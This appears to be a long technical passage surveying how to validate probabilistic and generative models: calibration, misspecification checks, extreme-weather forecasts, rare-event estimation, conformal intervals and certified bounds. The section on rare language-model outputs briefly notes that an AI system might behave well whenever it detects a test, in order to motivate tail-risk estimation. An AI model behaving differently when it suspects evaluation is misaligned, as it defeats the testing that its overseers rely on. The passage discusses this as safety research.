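*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured expected coverage on seven problems, including the spread of an epidemic and the masses of colliding black holes. It tested the main neural methods of the time and two older methods that keep the parameters whose simulations resemble the data. Training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations.

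In one study, researchers trained five networks at each size for amortized methods and checked each network on at least 5,000 new simulations, for a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points at the 90% level. Sequential methods concentrate their simulations on one observation, so the researchers had to repeat the whole procedure for 300 observations, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Evaluating one amortized method took around 200 days of processor time, compared with 2,800 for a non-amortized method.

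Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was usually worse with few simulations and in methods that target a single observation, even though those methods are designed to need fewer simulations. Large training sets did not guarantee good coverage.

Averaging the posteriors of five networks trained on the same data consistently raised coverage above that of the average single network, though sometimes not by enough. Training each network on a different resample of the data did not always help. Deistler and colleagues saw a similar improvement from averaging in 2025 with a 31-parameter model of a crab's nerve circuit. Each of their five networks was slightly overconfident, but the average had good coverage.

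Hermans and colleagues argue that scientists should prefer posteriors that are too wide to ones that are too narrow, because excluding a true value does more damage than failing to exclude a false one. This is reasonable for a physicist who wants to rule out theories, but less so for a hospital. In the earlier example of two forms of an illness, the collapsed model gave every patient a probability of 50%, which is as cautious as a probability can be, and acting on it led to 30 deaths among 1,000 people.

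*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) gives an example of how a failed test can mislead. Two methods were used to infer gravity and drag from the fall times of a simulated feather. SBC with 1,000 simulations strongly rejected a neural posterior estimator (p = 0.00003) but did not reject neural ratio estimation, which trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of parameters and data from mismatched ones (p = 0.22). Yet the rejected method had an average log density of 1.55 nats at the true parameters, compared with 0.90 for the other, so its posteriors were closer to the correct ones on average. A p-value measures the evidence for an error in the quantity being ranked, here the product of gravity and drag, and is a poor guide to how inaccurate the whole posterior is.

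The thesis also develops ways to prevent overconfidence. One, called balancing, adds a penalty during training, and the resulting posteriors were often close to calibrated or too wide. Another, meant for simulators too slow to provide much training data, uses Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of a network's weights. Delaunoy notes that some newer sequential methods stay valid in a region around the observation, so analysts can now test their coverage there.

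### When the simulator is wrong

Tests on simulated data can't detect differences between the simulator and reality, as Modrák and colleagues and Hermans and colleagues both point out. Suppose the hospital's laboratory machine reads 2 units too high, but the simulator omits this fault. A perfect posterior estimator would pass every test described so far, but its 90% regions would contain the true clearance for only 59% of real patients.

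Deistler and colleagues recommend checking, before any training, whether the real data lie within the range of the simulated data. This check is weak for a single patient because simulated readings have a standard deviation of 1.41, so a reading that is 2 units too high often looks ordinary. A threshold that flags 1% of simulated readings would flag only 12% of real ones. With 100 patients the fault is obvious, because their average reading is about 2, with a standard error of 0.14. But the same shift would appear if the machine were fine and the patients cleared the drug faster than the prior assumes, so the hospital would still have to find the cause.

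Records with several measurements need a distance that accounts for correlations. Suppose two measurements have a correlation of 0.95 in the simulator, and a real patient is 2 standard deviations above average on one and 2 below on the other. Neither value is unusual on its own, but the squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, is 160, and only 1% of simulated patients exceed 9.2. Deistler and colleagues also suggest fitting a density model to the simulated data and looking for real data with unusually low likelihood. This check can miss unfamiliar data because, as described earlier, density models can give such data a high likelihood.

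After inference, an analyst can run a posterior predictive check by drawing parameters from the posterior, simulating new data from them, and comparing the results with the real data. For a patient with a reading of 2, the simulated readings have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.22, so the real reading looks normal and the check misses the faulty machine. Deistler and colleagues warn that this check also can't establish that the posterior is right. A posterior with all its probability at a clearance of exactly 2 would produce readings centred on the real one and appear to fit even better.

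These checks detect misfit better when the data contain a feature that changing the parameters can't reproduce. Suppose each patient has three blood tests and the real measurement error is three times the simulated one. An alarm based on the spread of the three readings, set to go off for 1% of simulated patients, flags 60% of real ones. An alarm based on their average flags 14%. Neural estimators often compress the data into a few learned summaries first, and these may omit the spread. The correct posterior for clearance depends only on the average, so training doesn't reward the network for keeping the spread. The analyst should therefore check the raw data as well as the summaries.

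Detection rates like these depend on the fault, so the analyst should estimate the rate for each plausible fault by adding it to a copy of the simulator and counting how often the check detects it. The 2025 crab model passed a posterior predictive check against a real recording, but that check compared 18 summary statistics and would not reveal errors in features those statistics leave out.

The most direct evidence comes from real cases with a known answer. If the hospital measures clearance in 50 patients by a slower, more reliable method, 45 of the 90% regions, give or take 4, should contain the measured value. With the faulty machine, only about 30 would.

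### Importance weights for a single data set

When the likelihood is computable, the analyst can check one posterior without simulating any data. For each draw θ from the estimated posterior q, the analyst computes the importance weight p(θ) · p(x|θ) / q(θ|x), as in the earlier estimate of a VAE's log-likelihood. The weights are all equal if q is correct and very uneven if q is too narrow. In 2018, Yao and colleagues proposed fitting a Pareto distribution to the largest weights and using its shape parameter k as a diagnostic. A higher k means a heavier tail. The weights have infinite variance when k is above 0.5, and Yao and colleagues consider the approximation unreliable when k is above 0.7.

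Suppose q and the correct posterior are normal distributions with the same mean, and q's standard deviation is s times the correct one, with s below 1. Then k is 1 − s². If q's standard deviation is half the correct value, k is 0.75 and q fails. If it is 25% too small, k is 0.44 and q passes, although its 90% regions contain the truth only 78% of the time.

A low k means that the weights can correct the posterior, even if the posterior was wrong. If the hospital's method returns the prior, the weights are proportional to the likelihood, which has a maximum, so k is not positive. But reweighting the draws for a patient with a reading of 2 moves the average clearance from 0 to 1, which reveals the error. The analyst should therefore always compare the results before and after weighting.

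Importance weights can't reveal regions that the estimated posterior q never samples. If q for the thrown ball covers only the low throws, all its draws are low throws, so the weights look even and k is low.

Huggins and colleagues proved in 2020 that a posterior approximation can have a small KL divergence and still be arbitrarily wrong about the mean and variance. For example, let q be a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the correct posterior consist of 99% q and 1% of a similar curve centred at 1,000. KL(q || posterior) is at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, but the correct mean is 10 and the correct standard deviation is about 100. Moving the smaller curve farther away can make both errors arbitrarily large, while the divergence stays within the same bound. Nearly every draw from q has a weight close to 0.99 times the average for a perfect fit, so k would not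 reveal the problem either.

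## Testing the rare cases that carry the most harm

The thin-tailed river model is wrong only about floods, which come in 1% of years but do all of the damage. A check that counts every year equally gives those years only 1% of the weight. Training has the same bias. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, explains that training a weather model to minimise its average squared error rewards overall accuracy at the expense of rare events. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. A model can therefore forecast them badly and still have an excellent global score.

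### Generators with light tails

A distribution has a light tail if the probability of a value beyond t falls at least exponentially fast as t grows. If it falls more slowly, for instance as a power of t, the tail is heavy. Financial returns are a well-known example of heavy tails. Tam and Dunson (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* that a broad class of variational autoencoders, adversarial networks and diffusion models can produce only light tails.

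These models turn Gaussian noise z into an output f(z). The trained network f has a maximum slope L, called its Lipschitz constant, so moving z by a distance d moves the output by at most L·d. For a single output and standard normal noise, a classical inequality gives

P(|f(z) − mean| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²)).

With one latent variable z and L equal to 1, the output can differ by 6 from its value at z = 0 only if z is at least 6 away from 0, which almost never happens under a bell curve. The bound is the same for any number of latent variables.

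For L = 1 and t = 6, the bound is 2e^(−18), or about 3 in 100 million. If the probability of exceeding t in the real data falls as t^(−3), values beyond 6 occur about once in 200 observations. The model then underestimates their probability by a factor of at least 150,000. Tam and Dunson's own bound has the same form, but it covers several outputs at once and contains an unspecified constant, so we can't calculate such figures from it.

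They conclude that neither more data nor a larger network can overcome the limitation, which is true of the far tail, but a steeper network can match the tail further out before it fails. To match the t^(−3) tail around t = 6, the network needs a slope of about 6 there. Around t = 100, it needs a slope of about 170. Such data exceed 100 only once in a million observations, so a training set of 10,000 provides almost no signal for learning that slope.

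Tam and Dunson trained several adversarial networks and a diffusion model on 10,000 pairs of numbers from a Cauchy distribution, in which the probability of a value more than t units from the centre falls only as 1/t. About six in 10,000 such numbers lie more than 1,000 units from the centre. The generated samples matched the centre of the data well but contained no outlying values. An adversarial network trained on 4,096 daily returns of two American stock indices reproduced the correlation between them, but the returns it generated were much too concentrated.

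Some other choices of latent distribution do not help. Tam and Dunson prove that latent variables spread evenly over a sphere also give light tails, as do log-concave ones, a family that includes the uniform and exponential distributions. A modeller who needs a heavy tail has several other options:

- Draw the latent variables from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t. With 3 degrees of freedom its tail falls as t^(−3), and a network of bounded slope can pass that tail on but can't make it any heavier.
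- Model the logarithm of the data and exponentiate the output. A t^(−3) tail becomes e^(−3s) on the logarithmic scale, which exponential latent variables can produce.
- Use the network only up to a high threshold and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes, to the values above it.

The theorem also leaves out the noise that a VAE's decoder adds to f(z), which can have a heavy tail of its own.

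Each of these options replaces one assumption about the tail with another. If only the ten largest observations are far enough out to follow a power law, an estimated exponent of 3 has a standard error of about 1, so the data hardly distinguish t^(−3) from t^(−4). At 100 times the level where the tail begins, the two differ by a factor of 100.

### Withholding extremes from training

An analyst can test whether a model extrapolates to extremes by deleting every training record beyond a threshold, retraining the model, and testing it on records beyond that threshold. A control model, trained with the same number of records deleted at random, shows how much of any loss in accuracy comes from having less data.

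In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global atmosphere a few hours ahead. It forecasts later times by feeding its predictions back in. Their training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Stronger storms have lower central air pressure. In ERA5, Category 3 to 5 storms have pressures below roughly 988 hectopascals (hPa), and Category 5 storms below roughly 970. They trained each version of the model five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

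| Storms removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Strengthen fairly accurately, though somewhat too little |
| None of Category 3–5, but a random quarter of the other data | About the same |
| All of Category 3–5 | Stall at around 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 in one ocean basin | In that basin, many fall well below 970 hPa |

The control rules out the smaller training set as the cause. When a forecast began with a storm already below 988 hPa, the model trained without strong storms predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet its storm-track forecasts and its accuracy for ordinary global weather were similar to those of the other versions.

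Training on strong storms from another ocean basin helped considerably. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there. Strong mid-latitude storms, which have equally low pressures, were in all the training sets but did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physical processes that drive mid-latitude storms.

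The deletions may have caused the model to stall, because they left examples of storms approaching 988 hPa but none of a storm crossing it. The problem is worse for a model of a single quantity, such as the river's annual peak. If an analyst deletes every peak above 5.5 metres, a model that fits the remaining data perfectly gives higher peaks zero probability. This deletion test suits models that predict an outcome from an input. For a model of peaks alone, the analyst should keep those years in the training data, recorded only as "above 5.5 metres", and test whether the model predicts how far above 5.5 metres the peaks were.

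The Chicago group's follow-up paper, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Science Advances*, October 2026), examined forecasts of the April 2024 storm in Dubai. Around the city, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, while the maximum in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm, and a third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm.

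Heavier rain from similar storms occurred elsewhere in the training data. To find out whether GraphCast had learned from those storms, the researchers capped their rainfall at 30 mm and trained the model further on the altered data. Its Dubai forecast fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the right winds and pressures. The researchers call this learning from other regions "translocation" and found no evidence of extrapolation from weaker storms. However, the cap replaced the strong examples with false ones in which powerful storms bring only 30 mm. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GraphCast shares what it learns between regions than that it can't extrapolate.

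A model can predict extremes poorly even when they fall within the range of its training data. For five storms that brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm.

### Forecasting broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested far more cases in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They looked for places where the weather in 2018 or 2020 was hotter, colder or windier than anything recorded there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They then compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that solves the equations of atmospheric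 physics.

The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all 2020 weather, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking events at nearly all lead times. The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

Selecting cases by their outcome can distort a comparison like this, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. If an analyst scores river forecasts only in flood years, a forecaster who predicts a flood every year looks excellent. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observed weather, broke the old record, and HRES still did better. Their counts overstate the independent evidence, since one heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring grid points, but the result was the same in both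 years and across seasons and climate zones.

### Probabilistic weather models

All the AI models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison were deterministic, so each gave a single forecast instead of a distribution. Minimising squared error pushes such a forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm has a 30% chance of reaching 60 metres per second and otherwise stays at 20, the best forecast by squared error is 32, which matches neither outcome. A probabilistic model can give each outcome its own probability, so it may handle extremes better.

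Chalumeau and colleagues compared track forecasts from three probabilistic AI models with those from ECMWF's ensemble for 41 cyclones from 2025. The ensemble runs a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting points. Two of the AI models, FGN and a version of the diffusion model GenCast, had extra training on ECMWF's operational data. FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability density than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the storms, and GenCast did so for 78%.

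Both AI models tended to underestimate the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the bias of ECMWF's ensemble stayed below 10%. The AI models' ensembles also had calibration errors. An emergency planner could therefore trust them more about where a storm will hit than about how strong its winds will be. The test used only storms that had formed, so it could not measure how often the models predict storms that never form.

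The evidence on temperature is more favourable. Messori and colleagues report that GenCast's developers found it better than ECMWF's ensemble at predicting extreme heat and cold. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) reports that the ensemble version of AIFS scored 0.96 out of 1 for forecasting temperatures above the 99th percentile in China one day ahead. That score measures whether a model gives extreme days higher probabilities than ordinary ones, so a model whose probabilities were all ten times too low could still get a perfect score. Days above the 99th percentile also occur three or four times a year, which makes them a much easier test than record-breaking days.

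Findings on record-breaking weather conflict. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble extrapolating. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* reports the opposite for heat. Messori and colleagues found that independent evaluations of probabilistic models are largely lacking. A city that wants to use a probabilistic model for heat warnings should test it on record heat, and success there would not justify using it for wind.

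### Scoring the tail separately

Forecasters often score a model only above a high threshold, commonly with the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. For every level above the threshold, this score squares the difference between the forecast probability of exceeding that level and the outcome (1 if exceeded, 0 if not), then adds up the squares. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) proposes a weighted score from this family for comparing GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES.

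Scoring by squared differences can rank the more dangerous model higher. The table shows how the two river models score on whether the annual peak passes 6 metres, which has a true probability of 1% a year. The excess is how much higher a model's expected loss is than that of the true probability. The last row uses the earlier costs of 200 million per flood and 500,000 a year for a higher barrier.

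| | Thin-tailed model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a peak above 6 m | 0.01% | 3.1% |
| Excess squared error | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Excess log loss (nats) | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Excess yearly cost of the town's decision | 1.5 million | 0 |

Squared error ranks the thin-tailed model higher because its error of 0.99 percentage points is smaller than the wide model's 2.1. The threshold-weighted score gives the same ranking. Log loss reverses it because log loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities, and the thin-tailed model is wrong by a factor of 100. Ranking the models by the cost of the decision also puts the wide model first in this case, because it exaggerates the danger but still leads the town to build the barrier, which is the right choice.

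Which model is better can also depend on what protection costs. Messori and colleagues describe an analysis of heat and wind warnings in which HRES was worth more where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, because it missed fewer extremes, and AIFS where protection was expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms.

No scoring rule can make up for missing observations, such as the rare floods that most 50-year records don't contain. The analyst should therefore report how many extreme events a tail score is based on, because a score based on only two or three depends mostly on luck.

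### Searching for failures and estimating their probability

If the analyst can simulate the conditions that a model will face, an optimiser can search them for failures by adjusting the input, within plausible limits, to make the model's error as large as possible. In the kidney example, the correct posterior mean for a reading x is x/2, so the optimiser could look for the reading where the neural estimator's mean is furthest from x/2. Only about 4 in 10,000 simulated readings lie more than 5 units from zero, so an error there would hardly affect average coverage. The search can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen. It can also miss faults, so finding none proves little.

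Importance sampling can estimate how often rare failures occur. Suppose a simulator gives every storm a strength drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a flood forecast fails whenever the strength exceeds 5. The probability of failure is 2.9 in 10 million. A sample of 100,000 simulated storms has a 97% chance of containing no failures, and the zero-failure rule would require millions of storms to give a useful bound.

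The analyst can instead draw strengths from a bell curve centred at 5, so that about half of the simulated storms cause a failure. Each failure at strength x then receives the weight

p(x)/q(x) = exp(12.5 − 5x),

where p is the original density and q the new one. Storms without a failure count as zero, and the average over all the storms is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. With 1,000 storms, its standard error is about 7.5% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 600 million storms to be as precise.

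As with the importance weights for a posterior, the method works only if q covers every region that matters. If the forecast also fails below −5 and q misses that region, the estimate will be half the correct value, and its standard error will be too small to reveal the problem.

Splitting is an alternative when the analyst doesn't know where the failures are but can measure how close each case comes to one. It writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

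For increasing thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the probability that a score reaches the highest threshold is the probability that it reaches the first, multiplied by the probability of reaching each later threshold given that it reached the one before: P(score ≥ L_K) = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) · … · P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1)).

In the storm example, the analyst simulates 1,000 storms, keeps the strongest 100, and copies them until there are 1,000 again. The analyst then makes small random changes so that the copies differ, using a rule that keeps them above the current level and preserves the distribution of storms above it. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. After six rounds the level is about 4.75, and 29% of storms above it exceed 5. The estimated probability of a storm exceeding 5 is 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or 2.9 in 10 million, with a standard error of about 24% if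 the random changes work perfectly.

Splitting relies on cases getting gradually worse before a failure. If a forecast fails only when two sensors freeze at the same time, a case with one frozen sensor may look normal, and the algorithm then has no gradual worsening to guide its search.

Both methods estimate probabilities under the simulator, which may have the wrong tail. If an analyst uses the thin-tailed river model as the simulator, either method will give a precise estimate of one flood in 10,000 years, even if that rate is wrong.

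### Rare outputs of language models

A language model answers so many requests that even a one-in-a-billion failure may occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, measured how well several methods estimate such probabilities. The task was to estimate how often a small model, given random text from a specified distribution, would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They ran the model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies and selected tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few to expect the token to rank first even once.

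Two of the methods used importance sampling, oversampling input tokens that raise the target's score. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The main one of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, so n inputs give n² combinations, and counts how many would produce the target.

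This extrapolation assumes that the two parts are independent, not merely uncorrelated. Suppose an output requires both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme once in 30,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the output appears once in 900 million inputs, but if the same inputs make both parts extreme, it appears once in 30,000.

Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But the methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would not be known in practice.

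Searching for inputs that cause catastrophic behavior can fail because an AI system might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, or because the dangerous inputs might be too rare to find. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes starting instead from a distribution of inputs and approximating how each layer of the network transforms it. The simplest version models each layer's activations as a multivariate normal distribution with the right means and covariances. The model of the final layer then gives an estimated probability of catastrophe, even if nobody has found an input that causes one.

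The researchers give the example of a system that causes harm only if 20 internal features are active together. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 10^(−40). But if some circumstance activates them all once in a million inputs, they are not independent, and the true probability is at least 10^(−6). The researchers also point out that fitting each layer by KL divergence may favour features that matter for typical inputs over those that matter for catastrophes. The proposal needs a reliable detector of catastrophic outputs, which nobody yet knows how to build, and it had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

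*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the activations of small language models. The method fits a fairly heavy-tailed distribution to the activations, then moves towards the region that produces the target token. It avoids the independence assumption, but its accuracy depends on how well the distribution fits. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied on a model with two. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor may prefer that bias, but it would be expensive for a company that has to investigate every alarm.

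In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model responds to each test query with a particular harmful behaviour. Because a language model gives exact probabilities for its outputs, they can detect a one-in-10-million chance of a specific response without generating 10 million responses. They then use extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, to predict from the riskiest test queries how high these probabilities will go with many more queries.

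Suppose the query most likely to produce a harmful behaviour has a one-in-100-million chance of doing so among 100 queries, and a one-in-10-million chance among 1,000. If this highest probability keeps rising tenfold whenever the number of queries does, it will reach one in 10,000 among a million queries. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could hold for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method assumes that the tail of the distribution keeps its shape and that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is not true when an attacker searches for harmful queries.

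## Guarantees that can be proved and what they assume

Most of the checks so far give estimates. Mathematicians can also prove a few statements about trained models, but each proof covers a narrow property and depends on assumptions that someone has to check separately.

### Intervals that hold on average for any model

Conformal prediction turns the predictions of any model into intervals with guaranteed average coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe its simplest version, split conformal prediction. Suppose the hospital in the kidney example has measured the true clearance of 999 patients by its slower, more reliable method, and did not use these patients to train the model. To get 90% intervals, the analyst follows four steps:

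1. Predict each of the 999 patients' clearance with the model.
2. Compute each patient's score, which is the absolute difference between the predicted and the measured clearance.
3. Sort the scores and call the 900th smallest q.
4. For each new patient, report the range from q below the prediction to q above it.

The guarantee follows from ranking a new patient's score together with the 999 calibration scores. If all 1,000 patients come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, and so is no larger than q, the 900th smallest calibration score. With n calibration patients, q is the calibration score whose rank is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

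The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so the intervals are valid even if the model is bad. With the correct posterior mean as the prediction, q is about 1.16. A model that ignores the blood test and always predicts the prior mean gives a q of about 1.64. If the laboratory machine reads 2 units too high during calibration and afterwards, q rises to about 1.91. That is worse than having no blood test, but the intervals still contain the true clearance 90% of the time. If the fault starts after calibration, the hospital keeps using 1.16 and coverage falls to the 59% calculated earlier.

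Coverage varies somewhat with the calibration patients the hospital happens to have. With 999 patients, it will usually be between 88% and 92%. The number of calibration cases also limits how high a level the method can guarantee. With 50 years of records, the strongest guarantee the town can get is that next year's peak has at least a 50 in 51 chance of staying below the highest peak so far. The town would need 399 years of records to guarantee a level that the river passes in at most 0.25% of years, which is the threshold for building the higher barrier.

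### Why the guarantee does not extend to each patient

If the intervals miss the true clearance of every patient in a group that makes up 5% of the total, overall coverage is still 90% as long as they are right for 94.7% of the others. A doctor would prefer conditional coverage, which requires

P(true value lies in the interval | X = x) ≥ 90%

for every data source and almost every x, where X is everything the hospital knows about the patient. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, proved by Vovk in 2012 and by Lei and Wasserman in 2014, that rules this out in practice. Any method with this guarantee must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x, except at single values of x that have positive probability.

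The reason resembles the contamination argument about rare regions. If X includes exact measurements, the calibration set almost certainly has no patient with the same x. Patients at or very near x could have any clearance, and we could hardly ever tell from the data. The interval must therefore be likely to include any given number. One method satisfies this requirement but is useless, because it ignores the patient's data and reports "any number" 90% of the time and an empty interval otherwise.

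A weaker requirement is 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 5% of patients. The hospital can meet it by using the 995th smallest score instead of the 900th. At most 0.5% of all patients then fall outside their intervals on average, so even if they all belong to one 5% group, that group's error rate is at most 10%. For bell-shaped errors, the intervals become 71% wider. Barber and colleagues prove that no method that gives this guarantee for every data source can produce substantially narrower intervals. Extending the guarantee to every group that makes up at least 0.1% of patients would require at least 9,999 calibration patients with this approach.

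Prediction sets can be much smaller if the hospital names the groups in advance. If 50 of the 999 calibration patients are children, the analyst can sort their scores separately and use the 46th smallest for new children. That guarantees 90% average coverage among children, though not for each child. Barber and colleagues also study guarantees for groups of similar patients, where the size of the prediction sets depends on how complex the collection of groups is. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) reports that researchers have proved similar impossibility results for inferring the mean or median outcome at each x.

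The guarantee also weakens when future patients differ from the calibration patients. If up to 10% of future patients come from an unknown source, coverage could fall to 81%. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, note that existing corrections need either a known limit on the shift or observations from the new source. For simulated robots, they instead seek a performance guarantee that holds for a family of distributions of starting conditions. Each one mixes a distribution that their search has explored with a limited share of any other. In their experiments, this was more robust to shifts than standard conformal prediction, but someone still has to choose the limit on that share.

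### Bounds on the average loss

PAC-Bayes bounds limit a model's average loss on new data from the training source. The analyst fixes a distribution P over possible models before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution Q. If every loss lies between 0 and B, one common form of the bound is

loss on new data ≤ loss on training data + B · √((KL(Q || P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the N training records. Both losses are averages over models drawn from Q.

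The bound's usefulness depends largely on the KL term. With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, a KL of 100 nats adds a margin of 0.07B. A KL of 5,000 nats, which a network with millions of weights can easily reach, adds 0.5B and makes the bound nearly useless. With only 50 records, the margin is 0.24B even if training leaves Q equal to P.

Mbacke, Clerc and Germain adapted the approach to VAEs in *Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2023). They use the encoder's output q(z|x) as Q and the prior p(z) as P, so the penalty is the KL term from the ELBO. Their theorems bound the average reconstruction error on new data and the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the model's samples, which is how far, on average, probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The theorems assume limits on the slopes of the encoder and decoder,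 and the bounds loosen as the slopes or the KL term grow. A collapsed encoder has no KL penalty, so a small penalty doesn't show that the latent variable is useful. *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models* (2025) analyses both model families in one information-theoretic framework.

Even a tight bound on Wasserstein distance would not ensure the right decision about the town's barrier. The thin-tailed river model is about 2 centimetres from the true distribution, because it misplaces 1% of the probability by about 2 metres. The wide model leads to the right decision, yet it is 17 centimetres away.

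### Exact probabilities from restricted models

A normalizing flow gives an exact density for a complete record, but finding the overall probability that potassium is high means integrating over all the other measurements. Probabilistic circuits make such calculations easy by restricting the model's structure. A circuit starts from simple distributions of single variables and combines them by products and weighted sums. A sum may only mix distributions over the same variables, and a product may only combine distributions that share no variables.

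Suppose a circuit describes two types of patient.

| Type | Share of patients | High potassium | High creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| B | 70% | 10% | 5% |

Within each type, the two measurements are independent. The probability that both are high is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 21.95%. To find the probability of high potassium alone, the analyst replaces the creatinine factors with 1 and gets 31%. Dividing the first result by the second gives a 71% chance of high creatinine in a patient with high potassium. The same method works with 100 yes-or-no variables, without adding up individual outcomes. It needs only one pass through the circuit, which takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

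A circuit calculates probabilities exactly, so an auditor who uses one doesn't have to worry about a gap between an encoder and the true posterior, or about simulations that miss a one-in-a-billion event. But some quantities are still hard to compute even for the simplest circuits, in which all the variables are independent. As explained earlier, computing the total variation distance between two such models is #P-complete.

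The restrictions can also make a circuit fit badly. In the earlier example of a record with 100 entries, the last entry is 1 exactly when an odd number of the others are 1. A circuit that only mixes patient types, with entries independent within each type, would need 2⁹⁹ types to represent this exactly. A deeper circuit that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even needs only a few hundred parts, but the modeller has to find that structure.

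If a circuit fits badly, its answers are wrong even though they are computed exactly. For example, the thin-tailed river model has a simple formula that allows its flood probability to be computed exactly, but the result is a hundred times too low.

### Limiting the damage from small changes to the input

An attacker or a faulty sensor may change an input slightly and cause a large error in a VAE's output. Testing some changes can't rule this out for the others. *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces CIVET, a training method that limits the worst error. The certificate for a given input is an upper limit on the reconstruction error. For any change within a stated size, the error stays below that limit with at least 95% probability over the random draw of the latent variable z.

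The calculation has three steps:

1. Push the whole range of possible inputs through the encoder, layer by layer, to get a range for each latent mean and standard deviation.
2. Find a box in the latent space that contains z with at least 95% probability for every combination of means and standard deviations in those ranges.
3. Push this box through the decoder and bound the largest error that any z in it can cause.

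The certificate guarantees that the error stays within the bound at least 95% of the time, because z lands in the box at least that often and no point in the box gives an error above the bound.

Suppose a latent variable has a mean between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation between 1 and 2, and a box must contain it with 95% probability. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the box is symmetric around the range of means, the distributions least likely to stay inside have the largest standard deviation and a mean at either end of the range. The box must therefore run from −3.54 to 4.54. With 32 latent variables, the probability of staying inside must be 99.84% in each dimension to reach 95% overall, because 0.9984³² is about 0.95.

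Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard even for simple networks, so the first and third steps use interval arithmetic, which can overestimate it. For instance, if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0. CIVET trains the encoder and decoder to make the resulting bound small.

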